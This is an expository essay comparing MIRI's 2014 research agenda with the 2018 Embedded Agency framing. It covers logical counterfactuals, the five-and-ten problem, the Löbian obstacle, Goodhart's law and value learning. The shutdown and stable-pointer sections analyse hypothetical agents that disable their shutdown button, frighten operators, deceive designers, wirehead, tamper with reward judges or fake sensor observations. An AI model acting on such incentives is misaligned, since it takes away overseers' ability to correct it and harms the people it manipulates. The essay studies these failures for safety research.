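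Multi-level world-models moved because their purpose changed. In 2014 they were meant to help an agent learn values from labeled observations. In 2018 the agent needs several levels because it lacks the processing power to use its most accurate model all the time. It must decide when to switch to a more detailed model and how to translate between models that don't match. When two levels contradict each other, the cause may be harmless approximation or a serious mistake in one of them. Demski and Garrabrant also want world-models made of parts that people can understand, which keeps the link with human oversight.

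Anthropic reasoning is reasoning about how many copies of oneself exist. It was not among the fifteen problems listed in 2014, although Soares had considered an environment that runs two copies of the same agent. Demski and Garrabrant name the problem but say almost nothing more about it.

### Fitting the model in the agent and finding the agent in the model

Suppose someone solved naturalized induction as Soares and Fallenstein posed it, and gave the robot in the closed room a complete list of the environments that contain it, ranked by simplicity. The robot still couldn't accurately simulate any of them, because each would include the robot's computer and much more.

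Now suppose the robot has good rough models of the room that fit easily in its memory. It can predict where the boxes and the other machines will be, and it corrects the models when they fail. It may still not know which machine in its model is making the predictions, or that an anvil landing on that machine would stop the predictions. Solving either problem therefore leaves the other unsolved.

World-modeling and logical uncertainty have a common cause, because a robot that is part of its world is also too small to model it exactly. That may be why the two problems were easy to put under one heading. But being inside the world also causes trouble that more memory wouldn't fix. Road builders who react to a map, for example, would make it wrong however large it was.

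The texts also differ in who is supposed to use the answer. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a score for how well an agent would do in the real world, which an outside designer could apply. Demski and Garrabrant objected to that viewpoint in discussing Orseau and Ring's work on space-time embedded intelligence, which measures an agent from the position of a superintelligent designer who chooses what to place in the environment. They wanted principles an agent could reason with from its own position inside the environment. They kept the name "naturalized induction" but set aside most of the question Soares and Fallenstein had asked under it.

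Other researchers have continued to study agents that can include themselves in their hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study joint AIXI, a variant whose hypotheses have to explain the agent's own actions as well as its observations. Realizability fails for this agent because its actions come from a calculation more powerful than any of its hypotheses. In a world where each reward copies the last action, some sequences of actions make the probability it gives to the true rewards fall toward zero. Its loss then grows without limit compared with that of a very simple hypothesis, which can't happen to the original AIXI. But after a standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to 1, it learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. The negative result assumes that an adversary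 picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself.

A related agent, Self-AIXI, has to predict its own actions. Its guarantees require its real policy to be among the policies it considers, a condition called the grain of truth. Self-AIXI was proposed in 2023 without a proof that this condition holds for any particular set of policies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) satisfies it with either reflective oracles or a new construction, the reflective universal inductor.

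Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI, which MIRI's researchers developed in 2015, is an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. It makes the learning problem realizable again, and a computer can approximate one of the oracles it needs by making guesses that eventually settle. They consider its unlimited computing power a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would handle self-improvement.

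## Decision theory kept under its old name

Decision theory is the only one of the 2014 agenda's six topics that is also one of the four main topics of Embedded Agency under the same name. Its central question is also the same. Soares and Fallenstein asked what would follow if a fixed decision procedure selected an action that it does not in fact select. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent can reason about taking action B when it can prove that it will take action A. Both texts call this the problem of logical counterfactuals. The later text introduces it with a different example and adds a problem about how to act on what one has learned.

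### An exact copy and a 98 percent copy

A deterministic agent takes only one action, so to consider any other it has to suppose that its program gives an output it doesn't give. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Suppose each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Neither player can physically affect the other, so standard causal reasoning holds the other player's move fixed while it varies the agent's own. Defecting then earns 6 instead of 5 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so the agent defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. But two copies of one program always make the same move, so the only possible results were 5 each or 1 each, and the agent based its decision partly on payoffs of 6 and 0 that neither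 player could receive.

One could stipulate that if the agent cooperates, its exact copies cooperate too. Soares and Fallenstein then ask what counts as a copy. The other player might run the same algorithm written in a different programming language, or might act as the agent does only 98 percent of the time.

If the 98 percent held whatever the agent did, cooperating would be worth 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 on average, and defecting would be worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 6 = 1.1. But a record of agreement doesn't show that the rate would hold if the agent defected. Suppose the agent has cooperated in 98 of its last 100 games, and the other player is a program that always cooperates. The two have matched 98 percent of the time, yet the agent could defect and collect 6. To tell the two cases apart, the agent needs to know what the other program would do if the agent's own program behaved differently, which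 is the logical counterfactual it was trying to work out.

Soares and Fallenstein expected practical agents to face this problem, because other people and machines will act on imperfect but well-informed predictions of what those agents will do. They were optimistic about solving it and pointed to Bárász and colleagues (2014), who had written programs that read each other's source code and base their moves on what they can prove about the opponent. Some of these programs cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and no opponent can exploit them.

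### Five dollars or ten

The example that Demski and Garrabrant put first needs no second player. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. They write the agent as a program A and its universe as a program U:

```
A():
    search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
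    if the search finds a proof with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise return 10

U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

Each program can refer to its own code and the other's through a technique called quining. With a long enough search, the agent always takes the five, even though the universe pays out whatever the agent takes. One would expect the search to find no argument for the five and the agent to take the ten.

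The reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system is strong enough to reason about its own proofs and can prove "if P is provable, then P is true," then it can prove P.

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P)\rightarrow \Box P .$$

The agent proves the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0."

1. Suppose P is provable. Then a long enough search finds the proof. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
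2. The universe then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The agent has not returned 10. In standard logic, an "if … then" sentence with a false first part is true whatever its second part says, so the second half of P is also true.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much by examining the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

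Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking it yields nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. More thought doesn't help, because the proof contains no mistake.

Having the agent look for the shortest proof about the two bills and act on it doesn't help much either. The agent would take the ten in this simple universe. But if someone replaced U with a more complicated program that does the same thing, a non-spurious proof would have to work through the complications, while a spurious one could bypass them and might well be shorter.

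An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a related problem. To calculate the expected payoff of taking the ten, it has to divide by the probability that it takes the ten, which is zero if it is certain it won't.

The problem is older than both research programs. Demski and Garrabrant cite Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, a year before the agenda. In it, Fallenstein credits earlier work by Vladimir Slepnev. Writing as cousin_it, Slepnev had constructed an agent whose own reasoning leads it to choose the worse action in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012).

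The philosopher Gary Drescher had described similar reasoning in an August 2009 comment on Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). His agent chooses among numbered actions, and each action's value equals its number. The agent correctly values action 7 at 7 and then considers action 6. It knows that it always picks the best action, so it infers that if it picked action 6, action 6 would have to be worth at least 7.

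Fallenstein also found that an agent is vulnerable only if it compares the action it takes with one it doesn't take. An agent that seeks only a payoff of at least 7 can take any action it proves will achieve this, so it never needs a theorem about an action it rejects. But few designers would be content with an agent that never looks for anything better. An agent that departs from a default action only when it proves another is better has to compare the two, so it is vulnerable. The agent in the program above works this way, with the ten as its default.

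Soares and Fallenstein could have used the five-and-ten problem in 2014, since one of them had just written about it, but they chose the example of an agent facing a copy of itself. In 2018 the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent has trouble reasoning about its own decision, came first, and the copy became a secondary example. The new order suits the later framing because the five-and-ten problem involves only one agent, choosing between two bills.

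### Learning by exploring

People often reply that a real agent is never certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This uncertainty makes the probabilities defined but not sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. The agent concludes that going right is disastrous, so it goes left even if the right-hand path is better.

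A more promising repair, which Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent try every action with some small probability ε. Over many similar choices, the agent takes the ten a few times and sees that it gets ten dollars. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

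But an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. Suppose an agent that explores by acting at random applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if there were no chance of being caught. A single random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer may be unable to foresee it or may see no point in punishing a freak event. An agent that learned from this to steal whenever it could would never get the job.

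Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, had found the same two difficulties in agents that estimate their payoffs with a logical inductor, a market of traders that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. A trader with most of the market's money can bet that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten. The agent relies on the market's estimate, so it takes the five. The bet applies only if the agent takes the ten, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet the next day. If this continues, the agent keeps taking the five forever.

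Exploration fixes this, and the agent learns to take the ten almost every time. Garrabrant then changed the payoff so that the agent receives the value of the bill it takes plus 100 times the probability its inductor assigned to it taking the five. (He divides the total by 1,000, which doesn't affect the choice.) An agent that reliably took the five would get about 105, while one that reliably took the ten would get about 10. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so during exploration its prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes. The ten therefore always looks better by 5, and the agent learns to take it.

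Commenters disagreed about how fundamental the first obstacle was. cousin_it noted that an agent with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will finish, doesn't need forced exploration. He suggested that the problem might come from the approximation rather than the ideal. Eisenstat agreed that a modified logical inductor could solve the five-and-ten problem as posed, but he saw the problem as an illustration of harder cases, where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience.

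### Choosing the output of a function

MIRI's best-known work on decisions between the two texts was functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results, counting the effects everywhere that function is computed.

The idea comes from Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory. He explained it in 2009 with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on one display knows what the other shows, although no signal has passed between the planets. Yudkowsky therefore represented the unknown answer as a common cause of both displays. In the same way, an agent facing its copy can treat the result of their shared computation as the cause of both moves. If the computation outputs "cooperate,"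 both players cooperate, and if it outputs "defect," both defect, so the agent can compare a payoff of 5 with a payoff of 1.

Drescher objected that this assumes the link it was supposed to justify. He thought the objection was more serious when the two programs were only approximately similar, as in the 98 percent case. Yudkowsky also listed computations "uncertainly correlated to other computations" among the theory's gaps. Functional decision theory therefore uses logical counterfactuals but still needs an account of where they come from.

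*Functional Decision Theory* has had a mixed reception. MIRI recommended it in March 2018 as an introduction to the topic. Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed it for a philosophy journal and recommended revision and resubmission, but the editors rejected it. He published his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he wrote that he thought the paper's account was wrong.

Proofs don't readily supply the missing counterfactuals either. Garrabrant had informally conjectured a connection between logical counterfactuals and the length of proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case against it, in which an agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that doing so would yield 10.

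Almost every mathematician believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 should yield 10. But if the agent took it, Peano arithmetic would have proved its own consistency, and Gödel showed that only an inconsistent system can do that. The agent can therefore prove that if it takes action 1, it gets nothing. The proof is valid, but it poorly describes what action 1 would do, since nobody would expect a choice between two payoffs to make arithmetic inconsistent.

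### High card, low card

Other problems concern facts the agent might have observed but didn't, rather than actions it doesn't take. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate such problems with a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. She may show it to Bob, who then states a probability $p$ that it is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Bob loses the same amount if the card is low and $(1-p)^2$ dollars if it is high, so he does best by stating his true belief. He is in the next room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks. They play only once.

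Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she shows low cards as a rule, Bob will recognize a hidden card as high. With a high card she would then lose a dollar whether she showed it or not, so her average loss would be 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says ½ every time and she always loses 25 cents. Before the draw, Alice would commit to keeping the card hidden, but after drawing a low card she can save 25 cents by breaking the commitment.

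*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) proposed a kind of updateless agent. Such an agent keeps the card hidden because it follows the rule its earlier self would have chosen. With a low card, Alice would give up 25 cents to benefit a version of herself who drew a high one.

In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein mentioned updateless decision theory as a promising approach that systematically does better than causal decision theory. It has an agent follow the rule its earlier self would have chosen, which works well only if the earlier self could foresee every situation the rule must cover. In 2018, Demski and Garrabrant pointed out that an embedded agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self may not know enough to decide for it. They called the task of combining updateless decision theory with logical uncertainty "logical updatelessness" and listed it as a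 major open problem. None of the agenda's fifteen problems corresponds to it, so it is the clearest addition to this topic.

Garrabrant's second obstacle of 2017 gives the problem a precise form. The agent knows a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that a much more powerful predictor doesn't know. The agent takes either a five or a ten and receives the value of that bill. If the bit is 1, it also receives 100 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the five if the bit were 0. The best rule is to take the five on 0 and the ten on 1, which earns 5 half the time and 110 the other half, or 57.5 on average.

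An agent that uses its knowledge of the bit never learns this rule. When the bit is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its payoff, so it takes the ten. When the bit is 1, it can't change what it would have done if the bit were 0. It takes the ten every time and earns 10. A Bayesian agent could choose the rule using the beliefs it held before it saw the bit. A logical inductor's beliefs don't separate into a starting point and evidence that can be subtracted again, so nobody knew how to make it updateless. This form of the problem would have been hard to pose before 2016, because there was no logical inductor to build the agent from.

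### Whether the missing boundary explains the problem

Demski and Garrabrant attribute these difficulties to the embedded agent's lack of a function from actions to results. Arg max, the usual instruction to maximize, needs such a function. This diagnosis is convincing for the five-and-ten problem, because an agent like Alexei, whose action is a separate input to the function, could try 5, then 10, and compare the results.

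The card game is different because Alice has two clearly separate options and only the card passes between her and Bob. Her difficulty is that Bob can predict how she decides. Two copies playing the prisoner's dilemma on separate machines also have good channels in the ordinary sense. Demski and Garrabrant write of "several approximately you-shaped pieces" in the world, which treats an accurate model of the agent as blurring the agent's boundary. In that sense, having "no boundary" partly means being predictable. They come closer to a common cause when they write that the copies and the five-and-ten problem are hard for almost the same reason, which is prediction, by others in the first case and by the agent itself in the second.

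The missing boundary also doesn't show what should replace the missing function. Fallenstein's agent that settles for 7 is as much a part of its universe as the agent that takes the five, but it has no trouble, and neither do people, who take the ten.

A skeptic may conclude that agents just invent their counterfactuals, so there was never anything to find. A person who writes down the five-and-ten problem can see the right answer because they have already divided the universe into an agent and a hole where the agent goes, and Demski and Garrabrant concede that this division is "most of the work." Yudkowsky took a similar view in 2009, calling counterfactuals constructs that one may build in whatever way produces a winning decision theory.

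Demski and Garrabrant accept that the correct counterfactuals may be an illusion, but they think a mystery would remain, because intelligent agents in the real world somehow make decisions and nobody can yet describe how. A person choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten, who knows they will take the ten, may have an absurd idea of what taking the five would involve, such as having gone blind. This does no harm, because they still expect the five to turn out worse. The formal agent has an equally absurd idea about the ten, which leads it to take the five and lose five dollars. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that the usual account of choice can fail even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum. They don't expect future machines to make this particular mistake.

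This reply works even if counterfactuals are subjective, since some ways of inventing them lead the agent to take the $10 and others lead it to take the $5. But it requires a standard for telling good ways from bad ones. Everyone agrees on that standard when the choice is between two bills on a table, but when an agent faces a copy that matches it 98 percent of the time, people can agree on every fact about the two programs' past behavior and still disagree about whether the agent should cooperate.

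## Successors, correction and values merged into one topic

Robust delegation is the largest regrouping in the 2018 framing because it combines topics from all three parts of Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. Vingean reflection, originally part of highly reliable agent design, now shares a heading with most of error tolerance and value specification.

### Trusting a successor by proof

Soares and Fallenstein thought that a generally intelligent system might create a superintelligent one. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system reasons about the second. They compare a military drone with an AI general that has to run a whole war. Existing verification methods could ensure that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general would invent strategies that nobody had checked.

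The first system can't check its successor by working out what the successor would do in every situation. If it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle. The first system must therefore approve the second on general grounds. Soares and Fallenstein begin with agents that use formal logic, since people already use formal methods when they need very high confidence, as with autopilot software.

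Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in a formal system $T$ that the action is safe. The agent wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule in the same system. Let $S(b)$ mean "action $b$ is safe" and $\Box S(b)$ mean "$T$ proves that $b$ is safe."

1. The agent can't predict which action the successor will take. It knows only that the successor will take an action $b$ if it has found a proof of $S(b)$.
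2. To approve the successor, the agent has to get from "there is a proof that $b$ is safe" to "$b$ is safe." It needs to prove $\Box S(b) \rightarrow S(b)$ for every action the successor might take.
3. By Löb's theorem, which also produces the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, $T$ proves $\Box S(b) \rightarrow S(b)$ only if it proves $S(b)$ itself.
4. The agent therefore has to prove in advance that each of those actions is safe, and the Vingean principle says it can't.

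This is the Löbian obstacle. Designers can't remove it by adding an axiom to $T$ stating that whatever the enlarged system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged system would then prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. They could instead give the first agent a stronger system than its successor's, with an axiom that the weaker system proves only truths. But the successor would have to give its own successor a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

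Demski and Garrabrant describe an opposite danger, the procrastination paradox. An agent that trusts its later self without a reason can put off a task forever, because at every moment it expects to do the task later. The results they knew of avoid both problems only for limited kinds of agent, such as one that aims for a payoff above some threshold. Fallenstein's agent from the previous topic, which settles for 7, is an example.

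Soares and Fallenstein accepted that the obstacle might look like an artifact of formal logic, because practical agents will rely more on probabilities than on proofs. But they argued that many of the same difficulties had already reappeared in early probabilistic logics. Logical induction later solved several of these difficulties, though according to Wyeth and Hutter, self-improvement was still an open question for reflective AIXI in 2025.

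### The shutdown button

Programmers can easily correct an ordinary program by stopping it and changing the code. An agent with goals has a reason to prevent this if it expects to achieve those goals less well afterwards. Soares and Fallenstein reduce this difficulty to a toy case called the shutdown problem. The task is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press.

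Suppose an agent expects 10 units of value from finishing its work and none from being shut down, and thinks there is an even chance that someone will press its shutdown button. Its expected value is 5. If disabling the button uses up 1 unit, the agent can get 9 that way, so it disables the button. If its designers instead make shutdown worth 20, its expected value rises to 15, but it can get nearly 20 by frightening the operators into pressing the button. MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues), warns that rewards for shutting down on request have this effect.

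Armstrong's utility indifference makes the two outcomes equally valuable. Let $U_N$ be the agent's normal utility function and $U_S$ one that rewards only shutting down. The combined function is

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+\theta & \text{if somebody presses it}\end{cases}\qquad \theta=E[U_N\mid\text{no press}]-E[U_S\mid\text{press}]$$

where $E$ is the agent's expectation. In the example $\theta$ is 10, so the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, and it won't pay 1 unit to disable it. After a press $\theta$ is only a fixed bonus. The agent can then do well only on $U_S$, by shutting down.

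The same equality causes a new problem. If the button has a loose wire and repairing it would lose the agent a hundredth of a unit, the agent leaves the wire alone, because a working button is worth nothing to it. Taylor and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to cause or prevent a change of objective but has an incentive to keep the change possible. It must also have reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the mechanism. They knew of no design that met all these conditions.

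Simpler remedies looked worse. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent penalized for deception will look for ways to mislead its designers that don't meet the technical definition. They wanted an agent with no reason to deceive anyone, rather than one that tries and fails. Uncertainty about its goal can also make an agent careful around its operators, who know more about the goal, but only while the uncertainty lasts. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, a system wrongly becomes confident that people care only about feeling pleasure and acquires resources to put as many of them as possible on opiates.

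### Learning from labels and from people

A sufficiently intelligent system could probably work out what its designers had intended, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that this wouldn't make it care about those intentions. People, for example, understand why sex evolved to be pleasurable and use contraceptives anyway. Designers would have to build the system to pursue their intentions, and it would have to learn those intentions from examples, as a program learns to recognize pictures of cats.

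Teaching a system human values is harder than teaching it to recognize cats. Suppose designers label many scenes of happy people as good and scenes of needless suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits might be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and an agent that learned this rule might fill the world with crude animatronic figures. This could happen even if every label were correct, because none of the labeled scenes distinguished people from imitations of people.

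Ambiguity identification means getting the system to notice such a gap and ask about it. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable in which the US army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did very well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so it had learned to measure brightness. One method that would have caught this is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and answers only when they all make the same prediction. If it were shown an American tank in sunshine, the tank-type and brightness hypotheses would make different predictions, so it would ask a person.

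KWIK learning has useful guarantees only if one of the learner's hypotheses is correct. This is the realizability assumption again, which an agent smaller than its world can't make. Taylor and colleagues add that efficient versions of KWIK learning existed only for simple sets of hypotheses.

A system that asked about every gap would never stop asking. People care a great deal whether the happy figures are human and very little whether there is a breeze, and Soares and Fallenstein think an intelligent system should be able to learn which gaps matter by modeling its operators. One technique for this, inverse reinforcement learning, uses a person's behavior to infer what reward they are maximizing. Taylor and colleagues object that people are often irrational, ill-informed and incompetent, so a system that assumes their behavior is optimal will learn the wrong reward.

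Even a perfect model of the operators wouldn't contain answers they don't have. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of operators who want a machine to do what they would want if they were better people. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that the machine could work out what its operators would conclude with more information and more time to think, but they consider the idea still largely philosophical.

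### One agent hands its goals to another

Demski and Garrabrant treat all of this as one problem, in which an initial agent hands its goals to a much more capable successor. Economists call situations like this principal-agent problems, though the usual ones involve an employer and an employee of roughly equal intelligence.

Work on value specification and error tolerance dealt with the case in which people are the initial agent and an AI system is the successor. In the second case, an AI system is the initial agent and builds a more intelligent successor. In the third, the successor is the agent's own later self. An agent that learns for years will eventually know far more than it does now, and it has to rely on that later self to keep pursuing its present goals. Demski and Garrabrant also compare the problem to royal succession and to setting up organizations that keep their purpose over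 time.

One's own later self counts as a successor too, because people delegate decisions to it. Someone visiting a new city might plan a driving route in advance but wouldn't plan every step, because they trust themselves to work out the rest when they get there. A standard Bayesian agent never has to rely on this kind of trust. It knows everything that follows from what it knows, so if it knows that its later self will act rationally, it already knows exactly what its later self will do.

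Updateless decision theory looks strange when described this way, because the earlier self, which chooses the rule, knows less than the later self but has to choose among more options. With 3 possible actions and 10 possible observations, an agent that waits for its observation chooses among 3 actions, while the earlier self chooses among $3^{10}$, or 59,049, rules.

The common form also lets Demski and Garrabrant look at value learning from the successor's side. They ask readers to imagine trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may be too irrational to have consistent goals. It may want things that the helper can see make no sense. The helper may also be able to get the toddler to seem to want almost anything by choosing the right questions. The 2014 agenda had treated the second difficulty as ontology identification, which it put in a different part from operator modeling,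 and the third as a matter for corrigibility, but a helper would face all three together.

### Goodhart's law in four forms

The topic also includes material with no counterpart among the fifteen problems of 2014. When MIRI announced its new categories in March 2018, its two examples of recent work on robust delegation were papers on Goodhart's law and on "stable pointers to value."

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Demski and Garrabrant apply this to an agent that optimizes a proxy, something that usually goes along with what its designers want. The system that cured cancer by kidnapping test subjects and the world full of animatronics are both examples. Soares and Fallenstein had no general account of why such failures happen. Demski and Garrabrant use one by David Manheim and Garrabrant, which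 distinguishes four mechanisms.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever the proxy is imperfect. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get fairly good players, but they will be worse than the general trend suggests. Suppose a plan's score $x$ is its true value $V$ plus random noise, and that $V$ and the noise are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, each with variance $\sigma^2$. Then

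$$E[V\mid x]=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma^2}\,x=\frac{x}{2}.$$

Suppose the best of many plans scores 10, but its true value is on average 5. The other 5 is luck, which helped the plan come first. Halving every score would correct the overestimate, but it wouldn't change which plan comes first.

Sometimes the correction changes the choice. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, true values have a variance of 1, and the noise either adds or subtracts exactly 10. A plan that scores 9 almost certainly has a true value of −1, since the alternative is 19. A plan that scores −8 almost certainly has a true value of 2. The second plan is better even though it scores 17 points lower. An agent can work this out only if the calculation is feasible and its beliefs about the noise are right, so realizability is a problem here as well.

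In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. For example, umbrellas and rain go together, but carrying an umbrella won't make it rain. To avoid this mistake, an agent needs to work out what its actions would cause, which is the problem of counterfactuals from decision theory.

Extremal Goodhart is more worrying because there may be no warning. A proxy can work well over the whole tested range and fail at the extreme values that a powerful optimizer reaches. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a partial remedy by Taylor, the quantilizer. Its designers choose a distribution of actions in which the proxy's average error is below some number $c$. The quantilizer keeps only the fraction $f$ of actions with the highest scores and picks one of them at random. At worst, all the error is in the actions it kept, so the proxy overestimates the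 chosen action by at most $c/f$ on average. If $c$ is 0.01, choosing from the top tenth risks an average error of up to 0.1, and choosing from the top hundredth risks an average error of up to 1.

This allows designers to trust a set of actions without trusting any particular one, much as a person can safely take a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. But they still need to find a trustworthy distribution and estimate $c$. They will also be tempted to lower $f$, because performance will seem to improve until it fails, perhaps suddenly.

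In the last form, adversarial Goodhart, other agents manipulate the proxy for their own purposes. These agents have a reason to wait until testing is over. Demski and Garrabrant say that, roughly, regressional problems appear first as optimization gets stronger, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. A proxy that has held up under weak optimization may therefore have been tested only for regressional problems.

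### Stable pointers to value

None of these mechanisms would matter if the successor had the right goal instead of a proxy for it. Since its designers can't write the goal down, they might point the system to where the goal can be found. For example, they could press a reward button whenever they liked what AIXI did. But AIXI would do best by seizing control of its reward (called wireheading), as Bensinger had already noted, and it might behave well until it had the chance. Replacing the button with an intelligent box that judges the agent's behavior doesn't help, because an agent trying to get a high output from the box has a reason to tamper with it.

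Demski and Garrabrant find Daniel Dewey's alternative design more interesting. Suppose a robot can either clean a room, for which the box would give it 5, or rewire the box to give 100. A reward-seeking robot predicts the numbers it will receive, so it rewires the box. Dewey's agent uses the current box to judge the predicted result of each plan. Rewiring would leave a dirty room and a broken box, to which the current box would give 0, so the agent cleans the room.

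That removes the motive for tampering with the box but leaves open what the box should value. An agent that has to learn this from people needs to recognize them, and mistakes in doing so could bring wireheading back. Even an agent that correctly located human values might change them to make its task easier, for example by giving everyone a drug that made them want nothing except more of the drug. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that whatever designers mark as the source of value "gets hacked." A stable pointer would refer to people's values without giving the agent a reason to alter those people.

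Taylor and colleagues studied much of this problem in 2016, using the example of an agent meant to put a sandwich in a room. The agent could instead show the camera a printed picture, put a rock on the scale and trick the person who reports on the result. They suggested having it compare situations by what they imply about future observations, since moving the camera would reveal that the picture was paper. But an agent that plugged its sensors into a virtual reality could fake the future observations too. They thought it might help to use only features that change slowly, because entering the virtual reality would require a sudden jump, but they hadn't worked this out formally.

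### How well the common form fits

Putting correction, limited optimization and self-trust under one heading makes it natural to ask whether each proposed safety measure would survive when the agent builds a successor. A measure that wouldn't survive isn't worth much. Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantilizer has no special reason to build another quantilizer. The agent with utility indifference has the same fault, since it wouldn't give up even a hundredth of a unit of utility to put a shutdown button on its successor. Taylor and colleagues had seen part of this problem when they worried that a mildly optimizing system could modify itself or acquire more resources.

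But people and machines are in very different positions when they hand over their goals. If an AI system's goal is a piece of code, it can copy the code exactly into its successor. Its remaining difficulty is being sure that the successor will reason well, which Löb's theorem makes hard. People have no such code to copy, and removing the Löbian obstacle would not help them specify what they want. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge some of this difference, writing that someone who builds a separate agent faces the problem of giving it values more directly than someone who delegates to a future self.

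Human operators are also still there after the handover, so they can watch what their machine does and press the shutdown button. An agent that rewrites itself leaves no earlier version behind to object, so the shutdown problem has no clear counterpart between its present and later selves.

Correction and self-trust can even conflict. An agent that can keep its goals stable will make sure its later selves share them. Soares and Fallenstein regarded this tendency as the reason agents resist correction, so if an agent's goal is mistaken, solving the self-trust part of robust delegation would make the correction part harder. The conflict disappears if the stable goal includes accepting correction from people, but that requires treating people differently from other initial agents.

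The abstract relation between an initial agent and its successor doesn't specify whose goals deserve to be pursued. An AI system with the goal of curing cancer regardless of the harm would also benefit from a theory of how to build faithful successors. The 2014 agenda made this obvious by putting reliability and value specification under separate headings. The 2018 framing combines them under robust delegation, so readers have to remember which of the initial agents is human.

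### What moved and what disappeared

Most of the problems in error tolerance and value specification had moved elsewhere before 2018. The table shows where each one appears in MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda and in the current text of Embedded Agency.

| Problem in the 2014 agenda | 2016 machine-learning agenda | Embedded Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Vingean reflection, Löbian obstacle | Not a topic | Discussed under robust delegation |
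| Corrigibility | Part of averting instrumental incentives | Defined and listed, with no section of its own |
| Utility indifference | Part of averting instrumental incentives | Absent |
| Domesticity | Impact measures | Absent |
| Ambiguity identification | Inductive ambiguity identification | Absent |
| Operator modeling | Partly in robust human imitation | Part of value learning |
| Normative uncertainty | Not a topic | Absent |

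Taylor and colleagues discussed domesticity more fully in 2016 than the 2014 agenda had. They describe a proposal by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to measure an agent's impact by comparing the expected state of the world if it carries out its plan with the expected state if it does nothing. This measure would discourage an agent building a house for a homeless family from tearing down the neighbors' houses for materials. But it would also count the family's better life as an impact, so the agent might finish the house and then keep the family out. Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting effects that follow causally from achieving the goal. The quantilizer, which does appear in Embedded Agency, is related to this work but limits how hard an agent searches for a plan, not how much the plan changes the world.

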